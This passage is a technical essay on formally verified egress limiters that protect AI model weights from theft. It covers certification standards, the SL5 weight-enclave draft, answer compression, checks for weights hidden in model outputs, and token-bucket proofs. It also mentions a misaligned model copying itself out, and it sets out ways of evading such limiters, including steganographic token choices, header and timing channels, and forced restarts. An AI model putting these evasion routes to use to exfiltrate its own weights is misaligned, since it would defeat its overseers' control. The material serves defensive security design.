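European authorities and companies have tried to fit proofs into the existing certification system. The EURO-MILS project aimed to certify PikeOS at EAL5 or higher, with formal evidence that met the EAL7 standard. *Formal API Specification of the PikeOS Separation Kernel* (2015), by Verbeek, Schmaltz and their project partners, describes a model of the hardware-independent part of PikeOS that enforces security. They proved in Isabelle that this model satisfies intransitive noninterference.

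As with INTEGRITY-178B, people have to judge whether the code matches the model. In 2022, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified a version of PikeOS at EAL5+. Since EAL5 does not require a formal model, a buyer has to check the certification report to see whether the evaluators relied on the proof.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre first looked at seL4 in 2016 and tried to work out how the kernel's guarantees fitted into its procedures for assessing security products. According to its abstract for the 2026 seL4 summit, this work led the centre to invest in the software around the kernel, and in the last few years it has helped build several products and systems that use seL4. Continued investment by a national security agency is a sign that the guarantees are useful in practice. It is unclear from the abstract whether a product with a proof can skip any part of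 a British assessment.

### The draft European standard for operating systems

The clearest official recognition of proof is in a draft standard for ordinary commercial products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will apply in full from December 2027, sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It exempts products made exclusively for defence and those specifically designed to handle classified information, so it would cover a kernel on general sale but not a naval guard. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards for the act, and authorities will presume that a product meets the act's requirements if it follows the relevant standard.

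Early drafts of EN 304 626, the standard for operating systems, did not mention formal verification. June Andronick, of Proofcraft and the seL4 Foundation, objected that this would penalise verified products. The vendor of a proved kernel would also have to produce weaker evidence, for example by running a tool that searches the source code for memory errors the proof has already ruled out. The standard's drafters accepted all three additions she proposed.

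The version of April 2026, ETSI's *Cybersecurity (CYBER); Cyber Resilience Act (CRA); Essential cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), defines these three measures:

- a proof that the source code of all security-relevant parts matches a formal specification;
- a proof that the product protects stored data from unauthorised reading;
- a proof that it protects stored data from unauthorised changes.

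The draft also defines security profiles for different kinds of product, from smart-home devices to data-centre servers, and lists the measures each profile requires. Every profile that requires any measures lets the vendor choose between static analysis of the source code and the first kind of proof. No profile mentions the other two, so a vendor who proves confidentiality or integrity gets no specific credit for it.

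The penalty that Andronick described also remains. For routers, phones, personal computers and servers, the draft requires a second measure against memory errors. The vendor has to run the product while a tool checks for such errors, test its inputs at their limits, or write it in a memory-safe language, which prevents most such errors automatically. The vendor cannot substitute a proof. seL4 is written in C, so its vendor would have to do the tests. The tests are still useful because they also exercise the compiler, the processor and any unverified code, but the draft does not explain why a proof can replace the first measure and not the second.

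The draft's conditions for accepting a proof are mostly sensible. The vendor must document the tool, the specification, how to rerun the proof, and every assumption, in enough detail for someone to check that the assumptions hold on the actual product. An assessor reviews this material and must reject the proof if the specification does not describe the product completely. The list of assumptions is the most valuable item, as the faults in seL4's unverified code have shown, but the draft's pass and fail conditions do not mention it. An assessor who follows only those conditions could accept a proof without checking whether its assumptions hold.

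A strict assessor might also reject seL4, because the draft requires a proof for all security-relevant parts of the product. These surely include the kernel's boot and assembly code, which no proof covers. It would be more reasonable to test this code and document its correctness as an assumption, but the draft does not make clear whether that is enough.

The draft's requirements on timing are weaker than those a builder of guards would set. Vendors of operating systems for personal servers and some data-centre servers must either prevent known leaks through caches and similar hardware or describe the risk to the user. Vendors who choose prevention must show that the best known attacks fail, but no measure requires a proof.

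The standard is not final. The next version, ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); CRA; Cybersecurity requirements for operating systems* (2026), was open for public comment from 26 August to 25 October 2026. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *What the 17 draft CRA product standards require* (2026), the drafts were awaiting a formal vote in November and their wording could still change. Until the EU cites the standard in its Official Journal, a vendor that follows it does not get the presumption of conformity.

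### Why regulators hesitate

No authority discussed here requires a proof about the code. A panel at the 2026 seL4 summit explained why. Officials are reluctant to replace an established requirement with one whose effects they know less well, because they would then be more responsible for judging it. They also doubt that enough tools, training, services and qualified people exist. If an authority required proofs now, few vendors could comply and few laboratories could check the results. The bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are another reason for caution, because an assessor who does not understand a proof's assumptions may trust it too much.

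Supporters of formal methods reply that this caution keeps the field immature. Companies will not invest in better tools without a market, the market will not grow until authorities ask for proofs, and authorities are waiting for better tools. Dehnel-Wild, who now works for Kry10, which sells an seL4-based operating system, puts much of the blame on his own side. He says researchers promised too much, built tools that are painful to use, and seldom stayed to support customers as their systems changed.

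The draft European standard offers a way out of this deadlock by letting vendors use a proof without requiring one. Aviation authorities took a similar step in 2011 with DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C. It lets aircraft makers replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, but they must still test the software on the real hardware. Combining proof with testing suits a guard too, because most of the faults that remained after the proofs of seL4 and the three distributed systems were in places that tests can reach.

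## What an outbound limiter for model weights must guarantee

Even a faultless guard would let hostile software on the harbour system's secret side leak an encryption key within a day or two, because the key is so short. The weights of a large AI model can fill a terabyte (a trillion bytes), which is unusual for a secret, and a small part of them is worth far less to a thief than the whole. Their owner can therefore protect them by capping how much data leaves, without judging whether any particular message is harmless.

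Ryan Greenblatt made the case for such caps in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Suppose an attacker controls every computer that runs the model, but the only way out is a cable that carries at most 1 megabyte per second. Stealing the weights then takes

```
1 terabyte / 1 megabyte per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days
```

An egress limiter is a device that enforces a cap on data leaving over the outbound link. Encrypting or disguising the weights does not get them out any faster. The millions of lines of software that run the model can stay outside the trusted computing base, which then consists mainly of the limiter and whatever ensures that there is no other exit.

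Whether 11.6 days is long enough depends on how soon someone notices the theft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that Chinese state-sponsored groups have remained undetected in critical American networks for months or years. Against such intruders, a cap of 1 megabyte per second helps only if the theft itself is likely to raise an alarm.

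Greenblatt also considered a stronger version, in which everything the model sends out during its lifetime is smaller than its weights. His example was GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, with weights that he assumed would fill 100 terabytes. He imagined that it would write a short book of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of the world's 8 billion people, and that software could compress this text to a tenth of a bit per token:

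```
8 billion × 100,000 × 0.1 bits = 8 × 10^13 bits = 10 terabytes
```

A thief who took over every outgoing bit would get a tenth of the weights, but this result depends heavily on the assumed size of the model. Later papers use 1 terabyte as their example, and the same 8 billion books could then hold the weights ten times over. Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that the limits would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee.

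### The SL5 Standard

Anthropic adopted egress limits in 2025. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) cites Anthropic and Greenblatt as sources for the idea, and two of its five authors work at Anthropic.

The first detailed rules came in March 2026 from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from the leading AI companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, which means protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the adversary as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. They also count a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, although this first draft has no measures specific to that threat.

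The draft places every system that needs direct access to the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated network at a single site that runs only approved and signed code. Training, fine-tuning and answering requests all happen there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that the weights stay inside even if other defences fail and nobody detects the attempted theft. The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls, which describes preventing such theft as closely associated with cross-domain systems and guards.

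Data leaving the enclave reaches a larger company network, which has no connection to the outside world. The draft's main use case is a company whose AI models do its research, so the models' answers go to the company's own staff and machines. A company that sells answers to the public would need an external connection, which the draft prohibits.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the outbound volume small. The company can move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves. The model could also output only the plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside the enclave would carry out.

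The draft says the cap should depend on the size of the model and the expected attackers, but it gives no figure. It states that the whole approach assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and it calls for other controls where they are not.

### Fitting customers' answers under the cap

A company that serves the public cannot set the cap below what its customers need. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a provider that sends out about a terabyte a day. Its cap would have to be at least 11.6 megabytes per second, and a thief who took over the whole link could steal a one-terabyte model in a day. The cap would have to be higher to handle busy hours, and the thief could use the spare capacity at night.

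Formatting can waste most of the allowance. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues note in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that chat services often send each token separately, wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting. A token is about four bytes of text, so a terabyte of text could become some 50 terabytes of traffic. The provider should therefore add the formatting after the text has passed the limiter.

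The text also compresses well. In Greenblatt's scheme, an inner data centre holds the weights and generates the answers, while an outer one deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model whose theft would do little harm. The weaker model predicts each token, and the inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. A token to which the weaker model gave a probability of 99% takes −log2(0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits, and one to which it gave 1% takes 6.6 bits. The outer data centre makes the same predictions, so it can use the corrections to reconstruct the exact text.

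Rinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much this saves, using a small open model as the weaker one. Their compression ratios are relative to about 17 bits per token, the size of a token sent as a number from a fixed list. The last two columns of the table are calculated for 250 billion tokens a day, or about a terabyte of ordinary text, and assume a cap exactly equal to the compressed traffic.

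| Form in which answers leave | Compression ratio | Traffic per day | Time to steal 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | – | 1,000 GB | 1 day |
| Token numbers | 1 | 520 GB | 2 days |
| Corrections to the weaker model | 0.18 | 93 GB | 11 days |
| The same, with the weaker model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 47 GB | 21 days |
| A short rewrite of the answer, then compressed | about 0.03 | 16 GB | 64 days |

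The ratios of 0.18 and 0.09 come from real conversations with chatbots, and the last ratio comes from mathematics and programming tasks, so rewriting may save less in everyday use. Rewriting also changes what the customer reads. The exact methods require both copies of the weaker model to calculate identical probabilities, and a tiny rounding difference between two machines can garble the rest of a message.

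Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method based on the game Twenty Questions. A small model, Claude Haiku, drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its draft. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave it. By comparison, an average Opus answer to a problem from the AIME mathematics competition takes about 18,000 bits when sent as token numbers.

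On problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not, this method corrected between 7% and 72% of Haiku's answers, depending on the test. But much of the improvement did not come from Opus. On school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 23% of its wrong answers with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. Opus also had the correct solutions during these tests, which it would not have in a real service. The method is still far from replacing ordinary answers.

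### Checking the answers

A thief who filled the link with weights would crowd out the customers' answers, and the provider would soon notice. A more careful thief would hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by slightly changing their wording, then collect the pieces through customer accounts. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) developed a check for this kind of theft.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and uses a random number to pick one. If the provider records the random seed, a separate trusted server can later repeat the calculation and check whether it gets the same tokens. The server does this for a random sample of answers, and a thief must not be able to predict which ones. It can check a finished answer in a single pass, which is faster than generating it again.

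Honest runs do not always match exactly, because rounding differs slightly from one calculation to the next. In the experiments, this left more than one acceptable choice for about 2% of tokens. A thief can hide information only in these choices, so if the checking server would accept any of four tokens, the thief can hide log2(4) = 2 bits there. The researchers added up these possibilities for a model with 30 billion parameters and found that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the answers without detection. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one day.

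The check also produces false alarms, at a rate of 1% according to the paper's abstract and 0.01% according to its main text. If a provider checked all 250 billion tokens in a day, it would flag 25 million of them even at the lower rate. Its security team would have to look for patterns across many answers, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to do this. Their result also assumes that the checking server and the logs are sound, and that the thief has no other channel, such as the timing of messages.

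A thief can hide roughly 0.1 bits in each token the data centre produces (0.5% of 17 bits). At 250 billion tokens a day, that is about 3 gigabytes a day, so stealing a terabyte takes some 320 days. Cankaya and colleagues calculate a worst case in which 200,000 processors each produce 2,000 tokens per second and the thief controls every answer. The hidden channel then carries 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a terabyte in under three days.

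Compressing the answers does not shrink this hidden channel, because the number of tokens stays the same. A provider still has good reason to use both compression and the check. Compression allows a lower cap, which slows a thief who does not care about detection, while the check slows one who wants to stay hidden.

### Secrets that are too short for a cap

Suppose that hostile software inside the enclave finds a timing channel that carries 100 bits per second. The consequences depend entirely on the size of the secret:

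```
1 terabyte of weights:   8 × 10^12 bits / 100 ≈ 2,500 years
256-bit key:             256 bits / 100       ≈ 2.6 seconds
```

On a classified network this channel would be a serious failure, because a key, a password or the position of a submarine fits into a few bytes, but it hardly matters for model weights, which are far larger. An enclave therefore needs a weaker theorem than the harbour system does. The theorem must limit how many bits can leave in a given time, whatever the machines inside do. It can allow small timing leaks as long as they count towards the total.

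Keys and other short secrets need noninterference, which a cap cannot provide. At 1 megabyte per second, a 256-bit key passes through the limiter in 32 microseconds.

The secrecy of the weights may depend on such a key. The SL5 draft requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted disks. A thief who copies one of these disks in transit needs only the key to read the whole model, and the limiter would not stop the key from leaving. The draft requires AI chips in the enclave to keep the keys for their own encrypted data in separate hardware that the host computer cannot read. The disk keys need at least as much protection.

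Algorithmic secrets, such as a better way to train a model, are also short. One may fit on a page, and an employee can explain it in conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore makes compartmentalisation its central principle, which means limiting where a complete insight is stored and who has access to it. Separation between partitions can help enforce those limits on computers, but it does not affect what people remember.

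### Three designs

The research organisation RAND gives formal methods the largest role. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that run finished models and protect them from attacks by the most advanced states. These facilities would combine strict partitioning, data diodes and formally verified protocols for communication between security zones. The report recommends giving critical components as few features as possible and using a single engineering method from the first concept down to the circuits.

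Data diodes can separate the incoming and outgoing traffic of such a facility, but the outgoing diode would let weights through as well as answers, so something on that path must limit or inspect the data.

RAND's facilities would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access. These restrictions make proofs much easier to maintain, because code that never changes needs no new proof. They also make the facilities unsuitable for most commercial services, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND believes proven technologies are sufficient to build them today, but advises starting with detailed designs and prototypes.

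*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research, addresses a different problem, which is how companies can process confidential data on rented cloud computers without trusting the cloud's software or their own. All of a computer's traffic passes through a programmable network card, which is effectively a small separate computer. Whatever the main computer does, the card sends encrypted packets of a fixed size at fixed intervals and fills the gaps with dummy data, so someone watching the cable always sees the same pattern.

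The main computer and the card do not share a processor, so hostile software cannot signal to the card's programs through a shared processor cache. They do share a data connection, and the researchers restrict its use so that the main computer cannot slow the card down by flooding it. With this design, fine-tuning two Llama 3 models took 2.1–4.1% longer, and answering requests in batches was at most 1.4% slower.

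A fixed rate also limits the total volume. A card that sends 1,000 packets of 1,000 bytes every second can send at most 1 megabyte per second. But IOValve hides data only from people who lack the key. A thief with a customer account receives readable answers, including any weights hidden in them, so a weight enclave would still need the check on answers.

Users of IOValve rely on attestation to trust it: the card proves cryptographically which program it is running. Attestation does not show that the program is correct. A formal proof would have to establish that the size and timing of the packets never depend on the main computer. This property, noninterference with timing included, is hard to prove for a whole operating system but much more realistic to prove for a small program on its own card.

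Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for international agreements on AI, so that one country could show another that a data centre is not running undeclared work. The gateway sits on every connection between the data centre and the outside world and computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all the data passing through. An inspector can later demand the original data, check it against the hashes and have a secure facility repeat the calculations. The gateway also overwrites the parts of each packet that could hide a message and sends the packets on a fixed schedule.

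Neither country has to trust a processor supplied by the other. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals so that it can check the other's equipment, and the two sides generate random numbers jointly. A proof could complement these checks by showing that the rewritten parts of a packet depend only on the agreed rules and the joint random numbers.

Some small channels remain. The data centre's operator could fake hardware failures and encode information in where exactly an answer breaks off. The researchers estimate that each failure could leak about 13 bits and that 96 failures a day would be plausible. At that rate, the operator could leak nearly five encryption keys a day, but leaking a terabyte of weights would take more than 17 million years.

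The gateway records theft but does not prevent it, so it is not an egress limiter. A typical link of 100 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte in 80 seconds, long before an inspector asks to see the data. The gateway also exists only as a design and a slow software simulation, and its inventors want specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it.

### Training across sites, and smaller models

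The strongest practical objection to egress limits is that they would slow training across several sites. Companies increasingly want to train one model this way, and the sites have to exchange updates throughout the training run. An ordinary update contains about one number for each weight, so it is roughly as large as the model. A cap that delays the theft of the weights by 11.6 days would delay every update by about as long.

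The SL5 draft does not permit direct network connections between enclaves, so large updates would have to travel on disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make distributed training infeasible. They mention one speculative alternative, training in which the sites exchange disks once a day. They have also asked for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand state attackers, because the requirement might change if they can.

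The cap also protects small models less well than large ones. A 100-gigabyte model passes through a 1-megabyte-per-second limiter in 28 hours. Small models are also cheap to run, so they often produce more text relative to their size, which requires a higher cap. For this reason, Redwood Research expected upload limits to work best for a company's most capable model.

Thieves can also make a large model smaller before they send it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that they could shrink the weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality. The direct test of the factor of 16 used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the figure for the largest models is uncertain. But the possible effect is large:

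```
1 terabyte / 16  = 62.5 gigabytes → 17 hours at 1 megabyte per second
1 terabyte / 100 = 10 gigabytes   → 2.8 hours
```

The owner should therefore base the cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief. A smaller version is easier to steal, but size still offers some protection, since even 10 gigabytes is about 300 million times as long as an encryption key. A thief could also train a smaller imitation of the model inside the data centre and steal that. Greenblatt considered the training hard to hide because it would occupy many processors for a long time.

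An egress limiter does not stop an intruder who uses the model without taking the weights, for example to plan a cyberattack. The results may be only a few pages long and fit easily under any cap that customers could tolerate. The limiter also cannot stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk. To counter that, Greenblatt proposes thick walls, a single entrance, searches at the door, and a rule that staff inside work in groups and watch one another.

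## Designing and proving such a limiter

An egress limiter has an easier job than the harbour guard because it only counts, but its designer still has to show that it counts correctly. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Security Priorities* that the field work on a proved limit on how much data a network can upload. The design below is a hypothetical example of what such a project might produce.

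### An allowance that refills

The limiter sits on the enclave's only outbound link and keeps an allowance, which is a number of bytes:

```
at all times:   the allowance grows by r bytes per second,
                up to a maximum of b
when a packet of n bytes arrives:
    if n ≤ allowance:   allowance := allowance − n
                        send the packet
    otherwise:          drop the packet
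```

Network engineers call this a token bucket. The version in *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) also has a queue for packets that have to wait. Dropping them makes the limiter smaller, and the sender can try again later. The security theorem is:

```
in any interval of length t, at most b + r·t bytes leave
```

Suppose b is 10 gigabytes and r is 10 gigabytes a day, which might suit a company whose models work mainly for its own researchers. At most 310 gigabytes can leave in 30 days, and stealing a terabyte takes at least 99 days. However, up to 20 gigabytes can leave in one day if the allowance is full when the day begins. To limit the data leaving in any 24-hour period to 10 gigabytes, the company could set b to 1 gigabyte and r to 9 gigabytes a day.

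The proof tracks the sum of two numbers, the bytes sent since the interval began and the current allowance. Sending an n-byte packet moves n bytes from the allowance to the total sent, so the sum stays the same. Dropping a packet changes neither number. As time passes, the allowance grows by at most r bytes per second, and so does the sum. The sum is at most b at the start, so after time t it is at most b + r·t. The allowance never falls below zero, because the limiter checks it before subtracting, so the bytes sent can't exceed the sum and are also at most b + r·t.

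A statement that every step preserves in this way is called an invariant. The table follows it through one day, in gigabytes:

| Event | Allowance | Sent | Sum | b + r·t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The day begins | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hostile software sends 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Half a day passes | 9 | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Another half day passes | 10 | 6 | 16 | 20 |
| Hostile software sends 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

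In the second half of the day, the allowance reaches its maximum after growing by only 1 gigabyte, and the rest of the refill is lost.

The proof assumes nothing about the software inside the enclave or the contents of the packets. The same design might therefore work for interconnect limits, which cap the traffic between groups of AI chips so that countries can check whether others are keeping to an agreement. According to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, these limits also depend only on the amount and rate of communication.

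A limiter that never sends anything also satisfies the theorem, so the company must also prove that the limiter sends every packet the allowance covers. The company's service depends on this second proof, but the secrecy of the weights does not.

### Faults that a proof attempt would expose

The proof is so short that it may seem unnecessary, but small changes to the design break it. Suppose a programmer uses a simpler rule, which is to count the bytes sent since midnight and stop at 10 gigabytes. If the counter has 32 bits, it returns to zero after 4.29 gigabytes. It never reaches 10 gigabytes, so the cap never takes effect. A prover would get stuck at this point:

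```
known:      counter = sent
to prove:   (counter + n) mod 2^32 = sent + n
```

The equation fails, for example, when the counter is at 4,294,967,000 and a packet of 1,500 bytes arrives, because the counter wraps around to 1,204. A test that sent one gigabyte would not reveal this fault. A 64-bit counter can count 18 billion gigabytes.

Even with a 64-bit counter, the midnight rule still lets hostile software send 10 gigabytes just before midnight and 10 more just after it, which takes less than three minutes on a link of 1 gigabit per second. The proof fails at midnight because the remaining allowance jumps by 10 gigabytes while no time passes.

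A real limiter also refills its allowance in small jumps, because its clock ticks. If it adds a second's worth of bytes once a second, a half-second interval can include a whole refill, which makes the theorem false by a small margin. The designer can correct this by lowering the maximum by the size of one refill, about 116 kilobytes in the example. Such details have caused trouble in practice, including in the token buckets that police each connection in switches for AFDX, a type of aircraft network. *Time-accurate Middleware for the Virtualization of Communication Protocols* (2018) reports that the byte-based version may not work as expected, and describes an implementation that uses a frame-based version instead.

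Restarts are more dangerous, because if the limiter starts with a full allowance of 10 gigabytes, an attacker who can make it restart 100 times can steal a terabyte. *Open Packet Processor* (2016) describes a hardware token bucket that starts full when the first packet of a new connection arrives, which is reasonable for sharing a network fairly but not for protecting weights. The limiter should start with an allowance of zero, so that a restart can only reduce the sum in the proof. It should also have its own clock, because software that could set the clock forward by a day would gain up to 10 gigabytes each time.

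A limiter that caps everything the model sends out during its lifetime must keep its running total through every power cut rather than start again at zero. An attacker who restored an old total could use the same allowance again, so *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft technical specification for the internet, treats such counters and quotas as protected records that must resist rollback.

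A company may want two limiters so that its service continues if one fails. Two in parallel let out twice as much data, so the time to steal a terabyte falls from 99 days to 49, although the theorem still holds for each device. Giving each one half the allowance and half the refill rate restores the original bound. Two limiters in series are safer because an attacker has to defeat both, but the link goes down if either one fails. Thiergart and colleagues face the same problem with the encryption devices between sites. They require two in series, from different suppliers, and list as an open question how to provide spares for devices that block all traffic when they fail.

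The limiter also has to count the right bytes. Suppose it counts the contents of packets but not their headers. Empty packets then cost nothing, and a gigabit Ethernet link can carry about 1.49 million of the smallest packets per second. If hostile software can choose 20 bytes of each header, it can send

```
1.49 million × 20 bytes ≈ 30 megabytes per second
```

and steal a terabyte in about nine hours without using any of the allowance. The limiter must therefore count every byte on the wire or write the headers itself.

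The time at which a packet leaves can also carry information. To limit this, the device can make all packets the same size and release them only at fixed moments, say 1,000 times a second. Whether a packet leaves at a given moment reveals at most one bit, which adds up to at most 10.8 megabytes a day, about 0.1% of the daily refill. Filling the gaps with dummy packets, as Lee and colleagues do in IOValve, would remove this channel, but the link would then run at a constant rate, so the company could no longer save up its allowance for busy hours.

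### Three ways to build it

The designer could put the limiter on a programmable chip, write it as a program for seL4, or use a link that is physically too slow to carry more than the cap. The sizes in the table are rough estimates, except the seL4 kernel's.

| | Programmable chip | Program on seL4 | Slow link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted computing base | a few thousand lines of hardware code, the chip and its network connections | about 10,000 lines of kernel, the limiter program, network drivers and a processor | two transceivers and a clock |
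| Proof tools | model checking and induction | refinement | a one-line calculation and a measurement |
| What remains trusted | design tools, chip and stored circuit | seL4's assumptions, especially about devices that access memory directly | that the link has no faster mode |
| Can save up allowance for busy hours | yes | yes | no |

On an FPGA, the limiter needs no operating system. Its designer writes the circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog and can prove properties by model checking, in which a program examines every state the circuit can reach. A 64-bit allowance has too many values to examine one by one, so the tool uses induction. It shows that from any state where the invariant holds, the invariant still holds one clock tick later.

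Induction also finds faults that take a long time to appear. In a circuit that handles eight bytes per tick, a 32-bit byte counter takes 537 million ticks to return to zero. A tool that starts at power-on and follows the circuit for a few thousand ticks would miss a fault at that point, but an inductive proof can start with the counter almost full.

*GAROTA* (2021) combines model checking with theorem proving. GAROTA is a root of trust, a small component that the rest of a device relies on. Its developers automatically converted the Verilog code into a state machine and used the model checker NuSMV to verify a set of small properties. They then used a theorem prover to show that these properties together guarantee the intended behaviour of the whole component. For the limiter, the small properties could be that the allowance never exceeds b, that it falls by n whenever a packet of n bytes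 leaves, and that nothing leaves by any other route.

A design tool then turns the Verilog into a configuration for the chip, and a mistake at this stage could invalidate the proof. Some designers add another translation. Cliche and colleagues, for example, wrote their message filter in C++ and used a tool to generate the hardware code. For a circuit as small as the limiter, writing the hardware code directly is probably better.

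A program on seL4 can do more, such as write logs, check signatures or compress answers. One partition would receive packets from the enclave, a second would run the limiter, and a third would drive the outgoing link. Engineers would prove by refinement that the limiter's code follows the allowance rule. seL4's existing proofs would show that the receiving partition cannot reach the outgoing link directly, if they cover the processor used. The main danger is direct memory access, which a network card could use to carry packets past the limiter.

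Timing channels matter little here. Even without padding, a leak of 8 bits per partition switch at 1,000 switches a second is about 8 kilobits per second, less than 1% of a refill rate of 10 gigabytes a day. The SL5 draft raises a more serious objection because it calls for rate limiting enforced by hardware, which a program on seL4 probably would not provide alone.

The slow link needs the least proof. A serial line that carries 1 megabit per second can send at most

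```
1,000,000 / 8 × 86,400 seconds = 10.8 gigabytes per day
```

so stealing a terabyte takes 93 days. The line has no allowance to refill, so restarting it gains an attacker nothing. A public service that needs 11.6 megabytes per second could use 100-megabit Ethernet, which carries 12.5.

Redwood Research proposed cables that physically limit the upload rate. However, the equipment at the ends usually sets the speed, and a wire that carries 1 megabit per second may carry far more with different transceivers. Software can also switch many Ethernet transceivers between 10, 100 and 1,000 megabits per second. The designer therefore needs a transceiver with no mode faster than the intended limit, and must place it where the enclave's software cannot control it.

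A slow link can't carry over unused capacity. If nobody uses it at night, the next morning's traffic is no faster, and a 10-megabyte file always takes 80 seconds. The best arrangement is probably a programmable chip followed by a somewhat faster link. The chip enforces the exact cap and allows short bursts, and the link still limits the damage if the chip's logic or design tools are faulty. With a 10-megabit-per-second link, for example, operators would have nine days to notice the theft if the chip failed completely.

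### Published proofs of similar devices

The closest published example is a traffic policer, a program that limits how much each sender may transmit. Zaostrovnykh, Pirelli and colleagues verified one in *Verifying Software Network Functions with No Verification Expertise* (2019), using Vigor, a toolset they built for network programs. The policer is 725 lines of C. Its specification is 41 lines of simplified Python and took three hours to write.

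Vigor first finds every path through the code by running it with symbols instead of actual values. A theorem prover then checks each path against the specification. The policer and all the software beneath it had 309 paths, and the proof took less than an hour on a server with 28 processor cores. That time does not include the work of building Vigor and verifying its library of data structures.

The software beneath the policer includes a small operating system of about 2,000 lines and some 147,000 lines of standard libraries and network drivers. For comparison, Vigor's developers put Linux at 23 million lines. People still have to trust the hardware, the compilers, the program that starts the machine, Vigor itself, and about 350 lines of code whose correctness the team argued by hand. While attempting the proofs, the team also found eight bugs in the public versions of the packet-handling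 library and an Intel network driver. Some made the driver write to parts of the network card that it should not have changed.

To protect weights, this policer would need one allowance for the whole link instead of one for each source address. Its table had room for 65,536 addresses, so with an allowance of 1 megabyte each, hostile software that used all of them could send 65.5 gigabytes at once. A limiter with a single allowance is also simpler to prove correct.

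The label "verified policer" can also refer to a much weaker result. *Yaksha-Prashna* (2026) checks that a policer running inside the Linux kernel limits only external traffic, updates its records according to packet size and forwards all internal packets. This check is useful for finding programming mistakes, but it does not prove a limit on the number of bytes that leave in a given time.

Proofs about network hardware go back much further. *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013) lists work on router address lookup, the switching element of the Fairisle network, and networks inside chips. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018) concerns a combined hardware and software design for attestation. The AAMP7G's separation proof covered a more complicated mechanism than an allowance.

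AI has recently made such work much cheaper. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how Hickey directed a small group of AI agents that produced a compiler, a simple operating system and a processor design in five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The compiler has about 5,000 lines in Lean, and the operating system and its applications have 11,000. Hickey published detailed records for almost five days of the project, during which he spent about 37 hours on the work.

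Lean checks cover only part of the processor. The version Hickey submitted for manufacture on 10 August 2026 had 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The agents generated 288 of them from designs checked in Lean and wrote the hardware code for the other 614 directly. Tools outside Lean checked that the generated Verilog matched the Lean designs and that the final circuit matched the Verilog. Hickey notes that no public tool could import general Verilog into Lean at the time. The manufacturer expects to deliver the chips in May 2027, so nobody has tested a physical one.

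A limiter's allowance, packet counter and control logic would need fewer than 288 flip-flops, not counting the memory that holds packets. A specialist with AI agents could therefore probably prove this part in days or weeks. The network connections on either side would take longer, and so would producing evidence that the installed chip contains the verified circuit. Hickey is an expert in formal methods, so a team without such an expert would probably need more time, especially to get the theorem right.

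### Ways around the limiter

A thief can also avoid a perfectly correct limiter. Lee and colleagues, for example, require IOValve to be a computer's only network device, and treat plugging in another one as a physical attack that their design does not cover. Each way around the limiter needs its own safeguard:

| Way around | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Another cable | one entrance for all cables, and regular inspection |
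| Radio signals | metal shielding, and no wireless hardware in any equipment |
| Faulty or hostile design tools | a second limiter in series, built with different tools |
| A chip altered during manufacture | different suppliers, X-rays and electrical tests |
| A changed setting or stolen key | a cap fixed in hardware, and approval by two people |
| Opening or replacing the device | sensors that cut the link, and guards |
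| Disks carried out of the building | searches, and no one working alone |

Most of these safeguards come from Redwood Research and the SL5 draft. The draft requires protected cable routes for all enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. Staff must physically remove or disable the wireless parts of every device, and the racks that process the most valuable models need shielding against radio signals. Another open question is how far the secure areas may share power and cooling, since hostile software could, for example, signal through a computer's power consumption. Such a channel would mainly threaten keys and other short secrets.

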